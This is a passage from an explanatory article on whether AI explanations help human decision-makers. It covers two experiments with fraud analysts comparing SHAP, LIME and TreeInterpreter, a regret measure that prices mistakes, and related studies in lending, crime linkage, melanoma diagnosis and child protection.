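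The change that made the new model more accurate may also have made its explanations less faithful. The earlier version derived its diagnosis from the characteristics. The new version has separate outputs for the characteristics and the diagnosis, so that it can learn from images that no dermatologist had annotated. If the displayed diagnosis came from the diagnosis output, the model could have based it on something other than the characteristics it displayed. A dermatologist who checked those characteristics would still learn something true about the mole, and might diagnose it better, but would not learn why the model had called it a melanoma.

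## Fraud analysts working with and without explanations

The glioma and melanoma studies counted every wrong diagnosis equally, although missing a cancer is usually worse than raising a false alarm. An online retailer can put a price on each kind of mistake, and it usually learns within months whether a payment was fraudulent. Two experiments with the same three professional fraud analysts tested explanations in this setting, and their conclusions differed largely because of their designs.

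The retailer's model gives each payment a risk score. The system automatically approves low-risk payments and declines high-risk ones, and the analysts review most of the rest. They therefore mainly see the payments for which the model's predictions are least certain.

### The first experiment

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, showed the analysts 1,300 past payments. For 200, the analysts saw only the payment's details and history. For another 200, they also saw the model's score. For the remaining 900, they saw the details, the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter is made for models built from decision trees, like the one in this study.

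Every explanation listed in plain words the six features that had most influenced the score, with those that suggested fraud in red and those that suggested otherwise in green. All three methods used this format, so the comparison was not complicated by differences in layout, such as those between a chart and a paragraph.

The analysts had to approve or decline each payment. The researchers chose a sample in which half the payments were fraudulent, so approving every payment would have been right 50% of the time.

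| Information shown | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments declined | Average time | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s | 0.41 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s | −0.02 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s | 0.53 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s | 0.30 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s | 0.15 |

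The score made the analysts 25% faster, but their accuracy fell to barely above chance. The fall had a p-value of 0.08, which counts as significant only because the researchers used a 10% threshold. Accuracy with explanations was higher than with the score alone and lower than with the data alone, but neither difference was significant. The kappas come from the payments that all three analysts reviewed, about an eighth of the total. Jesus and colleagues suspect that this set was too small.

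After each explained payment, the analysts rated whether the explanation had covered the relevant information, helped them decide faster and been useful. TreeInterpreter received the most positive answers, especially for usefulness, and LIME scored significantly lower than the other two for speed. The speed ratings matched the analysts' actual performance, which was fastest with TreeInterpreter and slowest with LIME. But the analysts were also least accurate with TreeInterpreter. The differences in accuracy between the three methods were small enough to be due to chance, so this doesn't show that the analysts preferred an explanation that made their decisions worse. Still, their ratings couldn't be used to tell which method led to better decisions.

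LIME may have been unpopular because it was repetitive. One feature appeared in 90% of its explanations, and it used only 34 of the 111 available features, compared with 107 for TreeInterpreter. For the same payment, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared on average fewer than two of their six features. Unless the two methods measure different kinds of influence, at least one was often wrong about what had driven the score. The experiment didn't test which was more faithful to the model.

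### Putting a price on mistakes

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with new payments from the same retailer. They made several changes to bring it closer to the analysts' daily work and to test the explanations more strictly:

- Fraud made up 15% of the payments, the real rate, instead of 50%.
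- Analysts could escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague. The researchers assumed that the colleague would always be right but would need ten minutes.
- Each condition had 500 payments instead of 200 or 300.
- Two new conditions used sham explanations. One listed random features, and the other listed irrelevant details, such as the last two digits of an internet address.
- Analysts answered the same questions about their confidence and the quality of the information in every condition, including those without explanations. The researchers also interviewed them afterwards.
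- The main measure of a correct decision was the money lost through mistakes.

They call this measure percent dollar regret. With the values they chose, it is:

regret = (0.8 × value of legitimate payments declined + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all legitimate payments)

A legitimate payment counts for four times its value because the researchers expect the customer to spend another three times that amount in future. Declining it has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer, so the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the payment's value. Approving a fraudulent payment costs three times its value, because the retailer loses the goods, refunds the cardholder, pays fees and may attract more fraud. The researchers based these figures on the retailer's data and the analysts' advice, and found that other plausible figures led to the same conclusions.

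Suppose two analysts review the same ten payments. Eight are legitimate and worth $1,000 in total, and the other two are frauds of $50 and $500. Analyst A's only mistake is approving the $500 fraud, and analyst B's is declining a legitimate payment of $100, so both get nine out of ten right. But A's regret is 1,500 / 4,000, or 37.5%, while B's is 80 / 4,000, or 2%. If A had approved the $50 fraud instead, A's accuracy and number of missed frauds would have been the same, but A's regret would have been 3.75%.

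### How the conclusions changed

| Information shown | Regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 s |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 s |
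| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 s |
| With irrelevant details | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 s |

The score had lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first experiment, but now it raised accuracy by almost six points. It also saved 28 seconds per payment, about 22 of them because analysts escalated fewer payments. Regret hardly changed, however. The analysts caught about the same share of frauds as before, and their extra accuracy came from declining fewer legitimate payments, a mistake that costs less than missing a fraud.

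Amarasinghe and colleagues found that showing fraud analysts explanations made no significant difference to regret, accuracy or escalations compared with showing the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by about 16 and 14 seconds per payment, respectively.

Neither experiment found that adding explanations to the score significantly improved accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues nevertheless describe their conclusions as drastically different from those of the first experiment, by Jesus and colleagues, which they say found a significant gain from explanations. The clearest reversal between the two experiments is in the effect of the score.

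The share of fraud in the sample can by itself change whether analysts are more accurate with or without explanations. If the analysts in the first experiment had made mistakes at the same rates but only 15% of the payments had been fraudulent, their accuracy would have been about 77% with the data alone and between 78% and 81% with explanations. Analysts working from the data alone caught more frauds but declined more legitimate payments, and declining legitimate payments lowers accuracy more when fraud is rare.

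Accuracy can also be high when decisions are poor. In the second experiment, approving every payment would have been about 85% accurate, better than the analysts in any condition. If frauds and legitimate payments had the same average value, approving everything would also have produced a regret of about 13%, worse than in any condition. The LIME condition had the highest accuracy and the highest regret in the table, although its regret wasn't significantly different from the others.

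The second experiment was still too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm. Each condition had only about 75 frauds, so the fall in frauds caught, from 49% with the score alone to around 40% with explanations, could be due to chance. Regret is even less precise because a few large payments can dominate it. Explanations may also have had little to add to the score. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) compares how much people improve with how much they could have improved by using an explanation perfectly. For two studies in which people judged text, it estimates that potential gain in accuracy at roughly 10% and 15% over the AI's prediction alone. A similar estimate for fraud would help show whether the lists of features lacked useful information or the analysts didn't use it.

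### More confidence, but no better decisions

The analysts said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with the data alone and 24% with the score. Explanations raised this by more than ten further percentage points. The analysts also rated the information more highly when they had an explanation. As with the melanoma clinicians, their confidence rose without a measurable improvement in their decisions.

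When the explanations were shams that listed random or irrelevant features, the analysts' confidence fell back to about its level with the score alone. They also rated the information as worse than in the data-only condition, even though they had the same data plus the score. The clinician rating studies had no sham explanations as a control, but here the ratings show that the analysts could evidently tell a sensible list of features from nonsense. Yet regret was about the same with sham and real explanations, so the content of the explanations made no visible difference to the decisions.

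The order of the conditions complicates this result. The analysts saw SHAP first among the explanations and the shams last, and by then they may have learned to ignore unhelpful lists. Practice could also have raised their confidence over time, though it can't explain why confidence fell at the end. With only three analysts, one person's habits could strongly affect the results, but the effects on speed remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between analysts.

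In the interviews, the analysts asked for explanations that showed how the highlighted features related to past decisions. They also suggested using the explanations to rearrange the screen so that relevant details were easier to find. Either change would make the explanations part of the analysts' search for evidence, rather than an additional list to read, as they were in the experiment.

### Lending and criminal investigation

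Unlike the neurosurgeons' heat maps, explanations seemed to help in a field experiment on loans, *The Power of Disagreement*, by Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025). In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that loan officers who saw the reasons behind a recommendation didn't overrule it much more often, but they chose better when to do so. They were more likely to disagree when the reasons seemed inconsistent with one another, and disagreeing in these cases tended to improve the decision. As a result, they rejected fewer qualified borrowers without approving significantly more bad loans.

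The effect of explanations may depend on how much other information people have. In another field experiment, at an Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang (*1 + 1 > 2?*) found that evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both explanations and a large amount of information. But the fraud analysts also had detailed records alongside their explanations, so this combination isn't always enough.

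Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, studied six analysts at Britain's National Crime Agency as they used a tool that ranks past sexual offences by how likely they are to have the same offender as a new case. For each offence, the tool shows how much five features, such as distance and the victim's age, contributed to the ranking. The analysts found the tool easy to use but had mixed views on its usefulness. Eye tracking showed that they looked at all the features, and they often checked the tool's suggestions against a separate table of the offenders' behaviour.

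Supporters of familiar reasons hope for this kind of checking, but the study's research questions don't cover whether it led to more correct links. A follow-up could test that, because the researchers made sure every list of 20 offences contained at least one with a known link to the case.

In *Preference for Explainable AI*, by contrast, people acting as loan officers undervalued explanations even when the explanations made their decisions more accurate. A low rating therefore does not prove that an explanation is useless.

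Study design seems to affect results across a wider range of tasks, much as it did for fraud. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 27 articles and found that adding explanations to an AI's predictions improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. This means a random person with explanations would outperform a random person without them about 52.5% of the time. The gain was 0.28 standard deviations in studies at high risk of bias, but only 0.05, and no longer significant, in those at low risk. Haag excluded experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, so neither fraud experiment would qualify.

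### What carries over to medicine

Medical researchers could use sham explanations and a realistic share of sick patients without assigning monetary values to outcomes. If half the moles in a test were melanomas, plain accuracy would make an explanation look better than it is when it only led doctors to call more moles malignant. Balanced accuracy, which the melanoma studies used, avoids this problem but still doesn't account for how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other.

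In the retailer's formula, approving a fraud costs 3.75 times as much as declining a legitimate payment of the same value, but doctors and patients have no agreed ratio for comparing a missed melanoma with an unnecessary biopsy. Researchers can instead calculate how much worse a missed case must be than a false alarm for the better choice of model to change. HACHI's head injury model cleared 25 percentage points more of the uninjured children than the PECARN rule, but detected 3 percentage points fewer of the injuries. If 1% of children had a brain injury, using HACHI instead of PECARN for 1,000 children would avoid about 248 unnecessary scans and miss 0.3 more injuries. HACHI would be the better choice only for someone who considers a missed injury less than about 825 times as bad as an unnecessary scan.

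Medical decisions are also harder to score against outcomes. Whether a card was stolen doesn't depend on what the analyst decides, so researchers can score decisions on old payments. A doctor's reading of a scan doesn't change the tumour's grade either. But a patient's survival depends on treatment, as it did for the pneumonia patients with asthma, and researchers can't tell from old records what would have happened after a different decision.

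A randomised trial can deal with this problem. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports one in child protection, where an investigation can also change the outcome. For a random selection of reported families, teams of social workers could consult a risk score from 1 to 20 before deciding whom to investigate. Children in these families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group, although the overall rate of investigation was the same. A hospital could run a similar trial with a third group, in which doctors saw an explanation as well as the score, to test whether this prevented more harm than the score alone.
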